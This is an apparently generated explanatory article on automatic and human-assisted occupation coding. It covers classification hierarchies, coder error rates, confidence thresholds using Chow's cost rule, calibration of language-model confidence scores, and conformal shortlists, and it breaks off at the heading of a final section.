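# Automatic and human-assisted coding of text: when a classifier should answer alone and when it should offer an expert a shortlist

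## What is coding, and how can the work be divided between a classifier and a person?

Coding means assigning a free-text answer or record to one category of a fixed classification. Statistical offices code the jobs that people describe in a census and the goods they write down in spending diaries, and hospitals code discharge summaries. Nobody can count the answers until they are coded, because two people with the same job seldom describe it in the same words.

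Coding is a lot of work. According to Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, coding the 1970 Swedish census took more than 300 person-years. Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues (2026), in *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models*, report over two million job and industry descriptions a year for a single US survey, the American Community Survey.

Trained workers called coders used to assign every code by hand. Many offices now also use a classifier, which is software that scores each possible code for a given text. The office can record the classifier's top code without review, or it can show several candidates to a coder, who decides. That choice affects how much work is left for coders and how many wrong codes end up in the data.

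### From an answer to a four-digit code

Suppose a woman in a health survey gives her occupation as "bookkeeper", her duties as "invoices, keeping the books" and her employer's business as "furniture wholesale". Real answers contain about as little detail. The coder has this text, a list of codes, and instructions for matching the text to a code.

In the 1988 edition of the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO-88), entries 3433 (bookkeepers) and 4121 (accounting and bookkeeping clerks) both fit. Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026) use this pair in *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* to show how close two codes can be. The listed tasks are nearly the same, but the skill levels differ. Job descriptions often leave out the skill level, so the coder has to rely on coding rules or other clues, such as the person's earlier jobs.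 Suppose the coder correctly chooses 3433.

Each digit of the code narrows the group:

| Digits | The right code | The near miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 Technicians and associate professionals | 4 Clerks |
| 2 | 34 Other associate professionals | 41 Office clerks |
| 3 | 343 Administrative associate professionals | 412 Numerical clerks |
| 4 | 3433 Bookkeepers | 4121 Accounting and bookkeeping clerks |

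ISCO-88 has 10 groups at the first digit, 28 at the second, 116 at the third and 390 at the fourth. The 2008 edition, *International standard classification of occupations 2008 (ISCO-08)* from the International Labour Office (ILO), keeps the four levels and has 436 groups at the most detailed one. Such a classification is hierarchical, meaning that each four-digit group belongs to exactly one three-digit group, and so on up to the first digit.

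The position of an error therefore determines which tables it affects. If the coder writes 3439, administrative associate professionals not classified elsewhere, the last digit is wrong but every table at three digits or fewer is still right. If the coder writes 4121, the woman is counted in the wrong row of every table, including the coarsest. Lyberg illustrates this with six coders who each give the same case a wrong six-digit industry code. The first coder gets only the last digit wrong, while the sixth gets the first digit wrong and moves the case from manufacturing to mining.

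But the first digit is a poor guide to how similar two jobs are. Bookkeepers and bookkeeping clerks do much the same work, yet their codes start with different digits. So do the codes for some van drivers (8322) and for messengers and deliverers (9151), whose work is also similar. OPERAG, the language-model system that Langezaal and colleagues built, put 6.3% of one study's car, taxi and van drivers into 9151. The mistake is understandable, but it counts as a first-digit error.

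An error rate, the share of codes that differ from the reference code, means little unless the level of detail is given. In AsiaLymph, a study of lymphoma in Eastern Asia, OPERAG matched the reference code for 70.7% of 36,062 job descriptions at the first digit, 64.7% at the second, 55.8% at the third and 42.6% at the fourth.

Coders also code what the text says, even if it is false. Lyberg imagines a dentist who writes "brain surgeon" on the form. The correct code is the one for brain surgeons, and a coder who guesses the truth and assigns the code for dentists has made a coding error.

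### Four ways to share the work

A classifier might score the bookkeeper's answer at 0.55 for code 4121, 0.30 for 3433 and 0.10 for 2411 (accountants).

Manual coding doesn't use these scores. A coder reads the answer, consults the index and writes down 3433. Langezaal and colleagues estimate that one person can code roughly 2,700 jobs a month, so AsiaLymph alone would take one coder more than a year.

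The opposite extreme is to code everything automatically, which adds almost no cost per case. The computer records its top-ranked code, 4121, and the mistake enters the data with almost no chance that anyone will notice it.

Most real systems fall between these two. An office can set a confidence threshold and accept the classifier's top code when its score is above the threshold, leaving the rest to a coder. With a threshold of 0.90, the bookkeeper's answer goes to a coder, who works without any help from the classifier. Answers that score above the threshold never reach a person, and their share of the total is the automation rate. Splitting the work this way makes sense because classifiers are much more accurate for some occupations than for others. OPERAG gave the right four-digit code to 95.1% of AsiaLymph's primary school teachers but only 2.3% of its bookkeepers, more than half of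 whom it placed in 4121. A threshold works to the extent that scores are high for the teachers and low for the bookkeepers. If the classifier had given 4121 a score of 0.95, the office would have accepted the wrong code without review.

The fourth design is a shortlist for every case. The coder sees 4121, 3433 and 2411 side by side and picks one. A person therefore reviews even the classifier's confident mistakes, but also has to go through all the easy cases, such as primary school teachers. The right code also has to be on the list. OPERAG narrows the field to five candidates before it picks one. Those five included the reference code in 69.4% of cases, while the final pick matched it in 42.6%. A coder with that list could in principle correct about a quarter of all cases. In the roughly three in ten cases where the list lacks the reference code, the coder would have to notice that none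 of the five fits and search the index.

Thresholds and shortlists are easy to combine. The computer codes the cases above the threshold, and coders get a shortlist for the rest. Lyberg and Dean (1992), in *Automated Coding of Survey Responses*, already describe systems that show coders only the cases the computer could not settle. They also point out that "fully" automated systems are mixtures, since some cases always go to people. In this literature, "automated coding" therefore probably refers to the threshold design more often than to the automatic coding of everything.

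A coder who is shown a single suggested code, such as 4121, only has to accept or reject it. This is much like dependent verification, where a second person sees the assigned code while reviewing it and tends to let wrong codes stand. With a shortlist, the coder sees 3433 next to 4121 and has to compare them. The whole difficulty in the bookkeeper's case is choosing between these two codes, and a coder who sees only 4121, with a definition that fits the text quite well, may never consider 3433.

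### From dictionaries to language models

The US Census Bureau began coding geographic information by computer in 1963, and by 1972 its researchers had described the first algorithms for harder variables such as occupation. The early programs looked up each answer in a dictionary of descriptions with known codes and referred it to a coder if they found no match. Statistics Sweden first used this method in production for a complex variable in its 1978 Household Expenditure Survey. A dictionary that began with 1,459 descriptions of goods coded 65% of the purchases, with an error rate below 1%, and coders did the rest. The system for the 1990 US census added weights, so that words that pointed to few codes counted for more. From the early 1990s researchers increasingly trained programs on answers that people had already coded. Schierholz (2018), in *A Comparison of Automatic Algorithms for Occupation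 Coding*, tested ten algorithms, most of which learn in this way, and found the most promise in combining past answers with the official index of job titles. From 2012 the American Community Survey used a dictionary plus logistic regression, a statistical model that turns the matches into probabilities. In late 2025 the Census Bureau replaced this system with a language model trained on its own clerks' codes. The Australian Bureau of Statistics opened a machine-learning service to the whole Australian government in October 2025 (*Whole of Australian Government Occupation Coding Service*, 2025). OPERAG, from November 2026, needs no previously coded answers because it retrieves entries from the classification's index and uses a language model to reason over them.

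### Who decides what the right code is?

Calculating an error rate requires correct codes to compare with, but job descriptions have none, apart from the examples printed in the index. Offices therefore have to create them, usually by the method Lyberg describes: three or more experts code the same case, and the majority's code is treated as the true one.

To evaluate the 1965 Swedish census, three especially skilled coders independently coded a sample, and an expert decided the cases in which all three differed. All three coders agreed on a person's relationship to the head of household in all but 5 of 1,152 cases. For industry, a three-digit code, they agreed in only 475 of 553 cases, or 86%.

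The code that most coders choose can be wrong. Lyberg relays an example from cause-of-death coding, in which diagnosis X gets code 111 unless the record also lists diagnosis Y, in which case it gets 123. If a record lists both and two coders stop reading at the first instruction, they will outvote the colleague who read on, and the office will count that colleague's correct code as an error.

Experts also contradict themselves. Coders who received the same material twice, with a break long enough to forget it, sometimes changed more than 10% of their codes. Lyberg found considerable variation of this kind in the evaluation of the 1970 census, among the experts whose codes served as the truth. He concluded that complex coding has no experts, if an expert is someone who is always right. Gillman and Appel therefore warn in *Automated Coding Research at the Census Bureau* that a mismatch between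 the computer's code and the "truth" code is not always an error.

Carelessness explains only part of this. When Statistics Sweden looked for the causes of wrong industry codes in its Labor Force Survey, it attributed about 24% of them to the coder alone. Most of the rest came from the classification itself or from the aids coders used to apply it. Some categories require more detail than people give in their answers. Coders may also know more than the text contains. For example, ISCO-88 separates directors and chief executives from general managers by company size, which AsiaLymph's descriptions rarely mention. Langezaal and colleagues suspect that the human coders looked the employers up online.

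An organization's own coding conventions also matter, perhaps more than anything else. Agreement between coders is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the share of cases in which two coders agree and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each code. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *How Standardized is Occupational Coding?* (Massing, Wasmer et al., 2019) compared the codes that several German coding agencies had given to the same survey answers and found a kappa of about 0.5 at four digits. With hundreds of codes, chance agreement is very low, so this means the agencies gave the same code to about half of the answers. Some of the differences were systematic, which suggests that each agency was following its own conventions rather than making mistakes. Agreement was also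 lower for longer answers, possibly because each extra detail can point to another code.

Agreement between coders varies widely in other studies. Schierholz cites 61% to 83% in German studies, and in AsiaLymph, coding centres agreed with each other in 51% to 56% of cases. *Evaluating a respondent-led look-up tool for occupation coding* reports 95.1% agreement between office coders, which shows that coders can be highly consistent. But in the same study, the office coders' four-digit codes matched the codes respondents had chosen with a look-up tool in only 64.7% of cases, so high agreement between colleagues may mainly show that they follow the same rules.

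### How often human coders are wrong

A classifier that replaces human coders has to match their accuracy, which is far from perfect. In the 1970 Swedish census, the error rate for occupation was 13.5% even after verifiers had checked the codes. In the 1975 census it was almost 8%.

Lyberg called the second figure a good result but still serious. Between the two censuses, the office had merged categories that coders kept confusing, such as chemists with physicists and tailors with dressmakers. It had also encouraged coders to use the "non-specified" categories for vague answers and given them fewer variables to code. The improvement probably came at least as much from an easier task as from better coders. Elsewhere at Statistics Sweden, the error rate for occupation was 6.2% in the 1974 Labor Force Survey and 11% among university graduates, and the error rate for underlying causes of death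 was 3.2%.

Agencies have used such rates as targets. The US Census Bureau tuned its automatic system for the 1990 census to the error rate it expected of census clerks. The system coded 37% of occupations, and 11.8% of those codes were wrong. For its regular surveys, the Bureau tuned the same system to the lower error rate of its permanent staff. In tests, the error rate was then 6.3%, but the system could code only 14% of occupations. The language model that took over in the American Community Survey uses a threshold of 0.82, which gives an error rate of about 6%, also the most that the Bureau allows its clerks.

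These benchmarks are hard to apply across different sets of material. OPERAG's 42.6% at the fourth digit is an error rate of 57.4%, far above Sweden's 8%. But AsiaLymph's coders worked from Chinese answers and a Taiwanese classification, and the study team then translated the answers and converted the codes to ISCO-88, so some mismatches are weak evidence of classifier error. Langezaal and colleagues prefer to compare the 42.6% with the 51% to 56% agreement between coding centres, and describe their system as approaching human performance.

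That comparison is biased in the classifier's favour. It compares OPERAG's agreement with the final code with two centres' agreement with each other, but a third expert had settled the cases on which the centres differed. If two centres agree on 54% of cases and the expert sides with each of them in half of the others, each centre matches the final code about 77% of the time. By this rough estimate, the human coders are more than 30 percentage points ahead.

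## How is it decided which cases the classifier codes alone?

A sensible confidence threshold depends on how often the classifier is right at each score, which the office can measure, and on how much an error matters compared with a coder's time, which the office has to judge. Some offices make this judgement only implicitly, by aiming for a round figure such as 95% accuracy.

### The trade-off between errors and automation

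The measurement needs a sample of answers that have reference codes and were not used to train the classifier. For each answer, the office keeps the classifier's top code and its score. It sorts the answers from the highest score to the lowest and moves a cut-off down the list. At each position, it records the automation rate and the error rate among the answers above the cut-off. A plot of the error rate against the automation rate is called a risk-coverage curve, a term from research on selective classification, where classifiers may decline to answer. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) defines coverage as the fraction of inputs that get a prediction, and selective risk as the average loss on those inputs.

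If the scores are useful, the curve starts near zero and rises to the classifier's overall error rate when every case is coded automatically. The curve is flat if the scores are useless, because the top half of the list then has the same error rate as the whole list. Its shape depends only on how well the scores rank the answers, so halving every score would not change it.

Gweon, Schonlau and colleagues (2017), in *Three Methods for Occupation Coding Based on Statistical Learning*, measured how accuracy changed with the share of answers coded automatically, using 9,137 job descriptions from a German social survey. Their simplest method copied the code of an earlier answer that contained the same words, ignoring word endings and filler words. It was right about 95% of the time up to an automation rate of about 55%. Beyond that, the remaining answers had no match, so it guessed at random and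 its accuracy fell sharply. A second method looked for the most similar earlier answer and gave higher scores to closer matches. Its accuracy declined gradually, to 80% with 81% of answers automated and to 65% with all of them. An office that wanted 80% accuracy could therefore have automated about four in five answers, but the 20% error rate would be more than three times what the US Census Bureau accepts from its clerks.

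### Chow's rule

A risk-coverage curve shows the available combinations of risk and coverage, but not which one to pick. C. K. Chow worked out how to choose for machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters, where a person inspects whatever the machine rejects (*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, 1970, in Agrawala, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). Chow's rule accepts the most probable class if its probability is at least 1 − t, where t is a constant between 0 and 1, and otherwise rejects the case. No other rule rejects fewer cases at the same error rate.

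The value of t follows from costs. Let a correct answer cost W_c, a rejection W_r and an error W_e, with errors the most expensive and correct answers the cheapest. If the top class has probability p of being right, accepting it costs on average pW_c + (1 − p)W_e, while rejecting it costs W_r. Accepting is at least as good when

pW_c + (1 − p)W_e ≤ W_r,

which rearranges to

p ≥ (W_e − W_r) / (W_e − W_c) = 1 − t, where t = (W_r − W_c) / (W_e − W_c).

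If correct answers carry no penalty and the penalty for a rejection is a tenth of the penalty for an error, then t is 0.10 and the threshold is 0.90.

When t is 10%, a case that only just passes has a 10% chance of error, but most cases pass by a wide margin, so t is an upper limit on the error rate of the automated codes. At the US Census Bureau's threshold of 0.82, for example, t is 18% but the error rate is about 6%. An office that chooses its threshold to meet a target average error rate of 5% can therefore end up automating borderline cases that are wrong far more often, and that a coder might have coded correctly. Chow showed that the slope of the trade-off between automation and error equals t at any point, so near a threshold of 0.90, automating ten more cases adds about one error.

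Chow also proved that the errors can be counted without finding them. If R(t) is the share of cases rejected and E(t) the share that the machine gets wrong, then

E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ s dR(s).

Each automated case adds 1 − p to the expected number of errors, where p is the probability that its code is correct. Three cases with probabilities of 0.99, 0.96 and 0.90 add 0.01, 0.04 and 0.10. The total is 0.15 errors in three cases, an expected error rate of 5%. An office could estimate its error rate this way without any reference codes, provided that the probabilities are right.

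### When the alternative is a coder who also makes mistakes

In Chow's formula a rejection has a fixed cost. For an office, that cost includes the coder's own errors, and it depends on whether the coder starts from nothing or from a shortlist. Let L be the cost of a wrong code, c_m and c_s the cost of coding one case manually and with a shortlist, and e_m and e_s the error rates of the two methods. The expected costs per case are then:

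- automatic coding: (1 − p)L
- manual coding: c_m + e_m·L
- shortlist: c_s + e_s·L

In an invented example, coding a case manually costs 1, coding it with a shortlist costs 0.6, and a wrong code costs 20. Coders get 5% of cases wrong either way, so the total cost per case is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.0 for manual coding and 0.6 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.6 with a shortlist. If p is the probability that the classifier's code is correct, automatic coding is cheaper than manual coding when p is above 0.90, but cheaper than a shortlist only when p is above 0.92. An office that introduces shortlists should therefore raise its threshold for automatic coding slightly, because the alternative is now cheaper.

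| Chance that the top code is right | Automatic | Manual (5% errors) | Shortlist (5% errors) | Shortlist (8% errors) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.91 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The last column assumes that coders accept some wrong suggestions, which raises their error rate with a shortlist to 8%. The shortlist then costs 2.2, more than manual coding, so the threshold goes back to 0.90. A saving of 0.4 per case offsets only 0.4/20 = 2 percentage points of extra errors, so when errors are expensive, a shortlist that saves a lot of time can still cost more than manual coding.

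Automatic coding is cheaper when 1 − p < e + c/L, where p is the probability that the classifier is right, e and c are the error rate and cost per case of the human alternative, and L is the cost of an error. As errors become more expensive, c/L shrinks towards zero and the threshold for p approaches, but never exceeds, the coders' own accuracy, 1 − e. If coders are wrong in 5% of cases, a threshold of 0.99 wastes their time and adds errors, because cases the classifier has a 97% chance of coding correctly go to people who are right only 95% of the time.

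That argument unrealistically assumes that coders have the same error rate on all cases. Coders, like the classifier, find primary school teachers easier to code than bookkeepers. Suppose they get 1% of clear answers wrong and 20% of vague ones. For clear answers, manual coding costs 1.2, and automatic coding needs a score of 0.94 to match that. For vague answers, manual coding costs 5.0, and a score of 0.75 is enough. The threshold should therefore be lower for the cases coders find harder. If coders are wrong about an answer as often as the classifier is, sending it to them adds cost without reducing errors.

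The office therefore needs to use the coders' error rate on cases near the threshold in the formula, rather than their average error rate. It has to measure that rate directly, for instance by having experts recode a sample of those cases.

### When a score is not a probability

The rule uses a probability, but a classifier produces a score. The score can be treated as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated, which means that among answers with a score near 0.90, about 90% of the top codes are right.

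Suppose an overconfident classifier gives a score of 0.95 to a group of answers but codes only 80% of them correctly. The rule automates them, with an actual average loss of 4.0 per answer, when a shortlist would have had a loss of 1.6. Scores that are too low are less dangerous because, at worst, coders spend time on answers the classifier would have coded correctly.

If the scores are wrong but still rank the answers correctly, the office can choose the threshold from the risk-coverage curve without treating the scores as probabilities. This fails when the errors in the scores differ between codes. At a score of 0.90, for example, the classifier might be right 97% of the time for teachers but only 60% for clerks, so no single threshold suits both groups. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off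 when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

The office can also correct the scores. It takes a fresh sample of coded answers, notes each score and whether the code was right, and fits a curve that converts a score into the probability that the code is right. In Platt's method the curve is a logistic regression, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs)), where s is the raw score and a and b are estimated from the sample. Gweon and colleagues used it for a support vector machine, a type of classifier whose raw scores are not probabilities.

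The remaining miscalibration is usually summarized by the expected calibration error. This is the average gap between mean score and accuracy across bands of answers with similar scores, weighted by the number of answers in each band. A low value does not guarantee a useful classifier. If OPERAG gave every AsiaLymph job a score of 0.426, its overall accuracy, it would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate the jobs it codes reliably from the rest.

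### Thresholds on real survey data

After the 2021 census, the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) trained a logistic regression on 360,000 coded census answers and tested it on job descriptions. The ONS plotted accuracy against the model's score and chose a single threshold of 0.6, aiming for 95% accuracy among the automated cases. On held-out census answers, the model coded 73% of occupations with an error rate of 5%. The existing tool, which matched answers to a list of rules, coded 62% with an error rate of 14%.

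The logistic regression's scores were probably too low, so a threshold of 0.6 was less lenient than it looks next to the 0.90 in the illustration. The model's top code was right for 84% of all census answers, including those below the threshold, which works out to about 54% for the answers below it. The same calculation gives about 58% for the Labour Force Survey, for which ONS trained a separate model. Many of these answers must have scored well under 0.6, so their average score was probably lower than their accuracy. The curve still gave ONS a workable threshold, but a cost calculation with the raw scores would have sent too many cases to coders.

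ONS also tried separate thresholds for each code. On the census and the Labour Force Survey these were rarely better than the single threshold, possibly because many codes have too few answers to set one reliably. It then trained models on the two sources together and applied them, with thresholds for each code, to three other surveys. The thresholds aimed for an accuracy of at least 95%, and all three surveys fell short:

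| Survey | Thresholds | Automation rate | Error rate among automated cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census | single | 73% | 5% |
| Labour Force Survey | single | 70% | 4% |
| COVID-19 Infection Survey | by code | 66% | 10% |
| Annual Survey of Hours and Earnings | by code | 67% | 13% |
| Destination of Leavers from Higher Education | by code | 48% | 19% |

The last two surveys supplied fewer than 900 answers each, so their figures are rough. But the COVID-19 survey supplied about 64,000, and the model's error rate on it was still twice the intended maximum. A threshold that gives 95% accuracy on one survey evidently does not give it on the next. The model was also worse than the old tool at coding bookkeepers and payroll managers, a large group. In the COVID-19 survey, it coded 52% of them correctly, compared with 70% for the old tool.

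German results are similar. In 2021 Schierholz and Schonlau compared seven algorithms on five data sets. According to *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), they concluded that the choice of algorithm matters less than the characteristics of the data and of the original coding. The four algorithms that learned only from earlier surveys differed by at most three percentage points on any one survey. But one of them, tree boosting, which combines many small decision trees, agreed with the human coders on 76% of all cases in one data set and 59% in another. When it coded only the easier half of each data set, agreement was 97% and 89%.

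The gaps were larger when training and test data came from different surveys, and agreement fell by more than 25 percentage points in some cases. Training on over 144,000 coded answers from four surveys, plus the job titles in the official index, gave the best result on the fifth survey, but that was only 56%. This was partly because different agencies had coded the surveys, and some coders had used details that the algorithms did not get. Two of the algorithms also gave high scores to answers that were hard to code, and a threshold cannot catch this overconfidence.

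These classifiers are old, but others have the same difficulty. Langezaal and colleagues list three other automatic occupation coders that reached 17%, 20% and 26% on data unlike their training data. An office should draw a new curve for each survey, even if this means coding a few thousand answers by hand.

### Getting a confidence score from a language model

The older classifiers compute a score for every code as a matter of course. A language model writes text, so an office has to decide what to treat as its confidence. The main candidates are:

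- **Stated confidence:** the prompt asks for a percentage along with the code.
- **Agreement:** the model answers several times, and the share of runs that give the most common code is the score.
- **Token probability:** the score is the probability that the model assigned to the text of the code as it wrote it. A token is the unit, a word or part of one, in which the model produces text.

These measures can disagree about the same answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities but badly calibrated statements, or the reverse, and says evaluators should name the one they tested. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons reached different conclusions about which measure is best, and that the ranking can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay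 the same.

A model's stated confidence may take only a few different values, which limits where a threshold can be set. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B classify 872 film reviews as positive or negative. It used only eight different confidence values, and more than half of the reviews received exactly 95%. Leaving out the 23.6% of reviews with the lowest confidence gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. To reach 98%, an office would have had to leave out 39.7%, because no threshold in between was possible.

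Their solution uses the probabilities behind the digits. Suppose the model writes "95%", but the first digit had a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8. The tens digit then counts as 8.7 instead of 9, and the units digit gets the same treatment. This produced hundreds of different values, and 98% accuracy now required leaving out only 28.1% of the reviews. Averaged over four classification tasks, the methods compared as follows:

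| Source of confidence | Calibration error | Share of answers with one of the five commonest values | Cost relative to the label alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated | 0.235 | 92% | 1.7 |
| Agreement among four runs | 0.296 | 100% | 4.0 |
| Average statement over four runs | 0.238 | 45% | 6.8 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.283 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Stated, weighted by digit probabilities | 0.234 | 1% | 1.7 |

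Random numbers used as confidence scores had a calibration error of 0.223, lower than that of any method in the table. All five methods still ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than chance, so their scores are usable, but only after recalibration. The tasks had at most ten classes, while occupation coding has hundreds. A four-digit code may also take several tokens, and it is unclear how to combine their probabilities.

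Token probabilities can also be uninformative when a model reasons before answering. With reasoning switched on, the label's token probability scored 0.529 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reasoning has probably already determined the answer by the time the model writes the label, so the label looks near certain whether or not the reasoning was sound. *CLSGen* (2026) likewise criticises token probabilities for not reflecting the full reasoning process. On mathematics questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) got more informative scores by combining the probabilities of the whole reasoning text. Some providers do not release token probabilities, so their customers have to rely on the model's stated confidence or on repeated runs.

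The relationship between confidence and accuracy varies so much between models that an office should check it before relying on a confidence threshold. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) measured each model's accuracy on its most confident answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 92.7% of the time overall and 98.7% on its most confident 30%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as accurate on its most confident answers as it was overall. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 85.3% overall to 55.1% on its most confident 30% and 11.3% on its most confident 10%. A threshold that automated DeepSeek-R1's most confident answers would have accepted most of its errors and sent mostly correct answers to coders.

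Training can improve stated confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) adapts the Brier score, a penalty of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c². This is smallest at c = p, so overstating confidence raises the average penalty. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that another training method, CalibSFT, cut the calibration error of an agreement-based score from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on familiar kinds of questions and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar kinds. The error on unfamiliar kinds after training was still higher than the error on familiar kinds before training.

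### Falling back to a broader code

Chow's cost rule treats all errors alike and allows only acceptance or rejection. With a hierarchical classification, the computer can also assign a partial code, with the first three digits but not the fourth.

Meilame Tayebjee of INSEE, the French statistical office, presented a system of this kind at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Official Statistics (IAOS). Tayebjee's slides, *From Accuracy to Trust* (2026), start with an occupation classifier that has a test accuracy of 94.8%. At that rate, coding a million job descriptions without review would produce 52,000 wrong codes. The conference abstract describes a neural network with a separate output for each level of the classification. If confidence in the detailed code is too low, the system assigns the parent code instead. The framework also includes a training objective that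 uses the hierarchy to improve calibration, risk-coverage curves for choosing the threshold, and conformal prediction sets, which are lists of codes with a guaranteed hit rate. Recommended checks after launch cover changes in calibration, the distribution of scores and the risk-coverage curve.

Suppose the network gives 0.50 to bookkeepers (3433) and 0.45 to administrative associate professionals not classified elsewhere (3439). Both scores are well below a threshold of 0.90. But both codes belong to group 343, and if the three-digit output gives that group 0.95, the computer can record 343.

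Assigning only a three-digit code adds a fourth option to the cost rule. Its expected cost is (1 − p₃)L + d, where p₃ is the chance that the three-digit code is right and d is the cost of losing the last digit. In the example, with L = 20, this comes to 1.0 + d, which is lower than the shortlist's 1.6 if d is less than 0.6. The value of d may be close to zero for a table of broad occupational groups, but a three-digit code may be useless for a study of one particular occupation.

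In biology, *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (2026) used a threshold of 0.6 at each level below the top. Almost 6% of predictions at the second level fell below it, and without the fallback those images would have had no valid prediction. Raising the threshold produced fewer but more accurate predictions at every level where it applied.

Information from the broader levels can also improve the detailed code. When Gweon and colleagues averaged the probabilities from a three-digit and a four-digit model, accuracy at full automation rose from 52% to 59%. The gain may be smaller with other methods. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* cites a gain of one to two percentage points for a 2024 method that uses the hierarchy.

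Falling back to a broader code helps only when the competing codes share a parent. The three candidate codes for the bookkeeper in the health survey, 4121, 3433 and 2411, differ in their first digit. The classifier gives even the broadest group, clerks, no more than 0.55, so it can't assign a broader code and the case has to go to a coder.

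## How should a shortlist be built?

Once the bookkeeper's answer goes to a coder, the office has to decide how many of the classifier's codes to show. Two would be enough here, because the right code, 3433, ranks second. One would be enough for most primary school teachers, but ten might be too few for someone who wrote only "office work".

The simplest design shows the k highest-scored codes for every answer, such as the top five. The office measures top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the right code is among those k, on a coded sample and picks the smallest k that is good enough. This is easy to program and explain. But k has to be large enough for the hard cases, so with a list of five, coders see four useless codes even for an easy answer like "teacher". The length of the list also doesn't reflect the classifier's confidence.

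### Lists of varying length

A conformal prediction set is a shortlist that grows and shrinks with the classifier's uncertainty. The office chooses what share of lists may lack the right code, then calculates a cut-off that keeps to it. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, set out the usual version:

1. Take n answers that have reference codes and that the classifier did not learn from. This is the calibration sample. Choose a miss rate α.
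2. Give each answer the score s = 1 − f(x)_y, where f(x)_y is the probability that the classifier assigned to the reference code y for the answer x. A high score means that the right code got a low probability.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new answer, list every code with a score of at most q, which means a probability of at least 1 − q.

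With 99 calibration cases and a miss rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the coder sees every code with a probability of at least 0.15. Three invented answers would get these lists:

| Answer | Highest probabilities | Top-three list | Conformal list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Bookkeeper" | 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 | 3 codes | 2 codes |
| "Primary school teacher" | 0.96, 0.02, 0.01 | 3 codes | 1 code |
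| "Office work" | 0.12, 0.11, 0.09 | 3 codes | none |

The method works because the new answer's score for its right code is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 old scores, as long as the new answer comes from the same source as the sample. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and whenever it is, the right code is on the list.

This argument doesn't require calibrated probabilities, which is useful because confidence scores can be very unreliable. A bad classifier makes the lists longer, but they still contain the right code as often as the office wanted. However, the classifier must score every code. OPERAG keeps only five candidates, which lack the reference code in about 31% of cases. If all other codes are given probability zero, the 90th score in a sample of 99 will almost certainly be 1, and the shortlist will have to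 include the entire classification.

The empty list for "office work" doesn't break the guarantee, because it counts towards the permitted 10%, but it is useless to a coder. When the list is empty, an office can show the top code or open the full index. It can also use another score, which adds up the probabilities from the most likely code downwards until the sum reaches a threshold, so a vague answer gets a long list instead of none. A popular variant, RAPS (regularized adaptive prediction sets), adds a penalty for each code after the first few to keep lists short.

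### A guarantee that holds only on average

The guaranteed 90% is an average over all the calibration samples the office could have drawn, so the hit rate for its actual sample can be higher or lower. According to *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022), this rate follows a beta distribution, which has parameters 90 and 10 for 99 calibration cases and a 10% miss rate. The true hit rate is then between about 83% and 95% in 19 out of 20 samples. With 9,999 cases, the range narrows to about 0.6 percentage points either side of 90%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the usual guarantee, which holds for any sample size, may encourage clinicians to rely on samples that are too small. Statistical offices have less reason to use small samples, because some of them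 have hundreds of thousands of coded answers.

The 90% is also an average over codes. Suppose common occupations make up 90% of answers and their lists miss the right code 5% of the time. The lists for rare occupations could then miss it 55% of the time, and the overall miss rate would still be 10%. A separate threshold for each code would fix this, but each threshold needs its own calibration cases. Even 99 cases for each of the 436 ISCO-08 groups would require about 43,000 coded answers, and a random sample would have to be much larger to include 99 people with the rarest jobs.

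An office that codes some answers automatically should calibrate its shortlists on the kind of answers it sends to coders. Say it automates the 60% of answers with the highest scores, and 95% of those codes are right. If it calibrated its lists on all answers and they miss the right code 10% of the time overall, they miss it for about (0.10 − 0.6 × 0.05) / 0.4 = 17.5% of the 40% that go to coders.

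Finally, the rank argument fails when new answers come from a different source than the sample. This happens easily in occupation coding, as it did when the ONS thresholds missed their 95% target on new surveys. Some conformal methods adjust the cut-off after each miss, but an office learns of a miss only if someone determines the right code without relying on the list.

### Do people choose better from variable lists?

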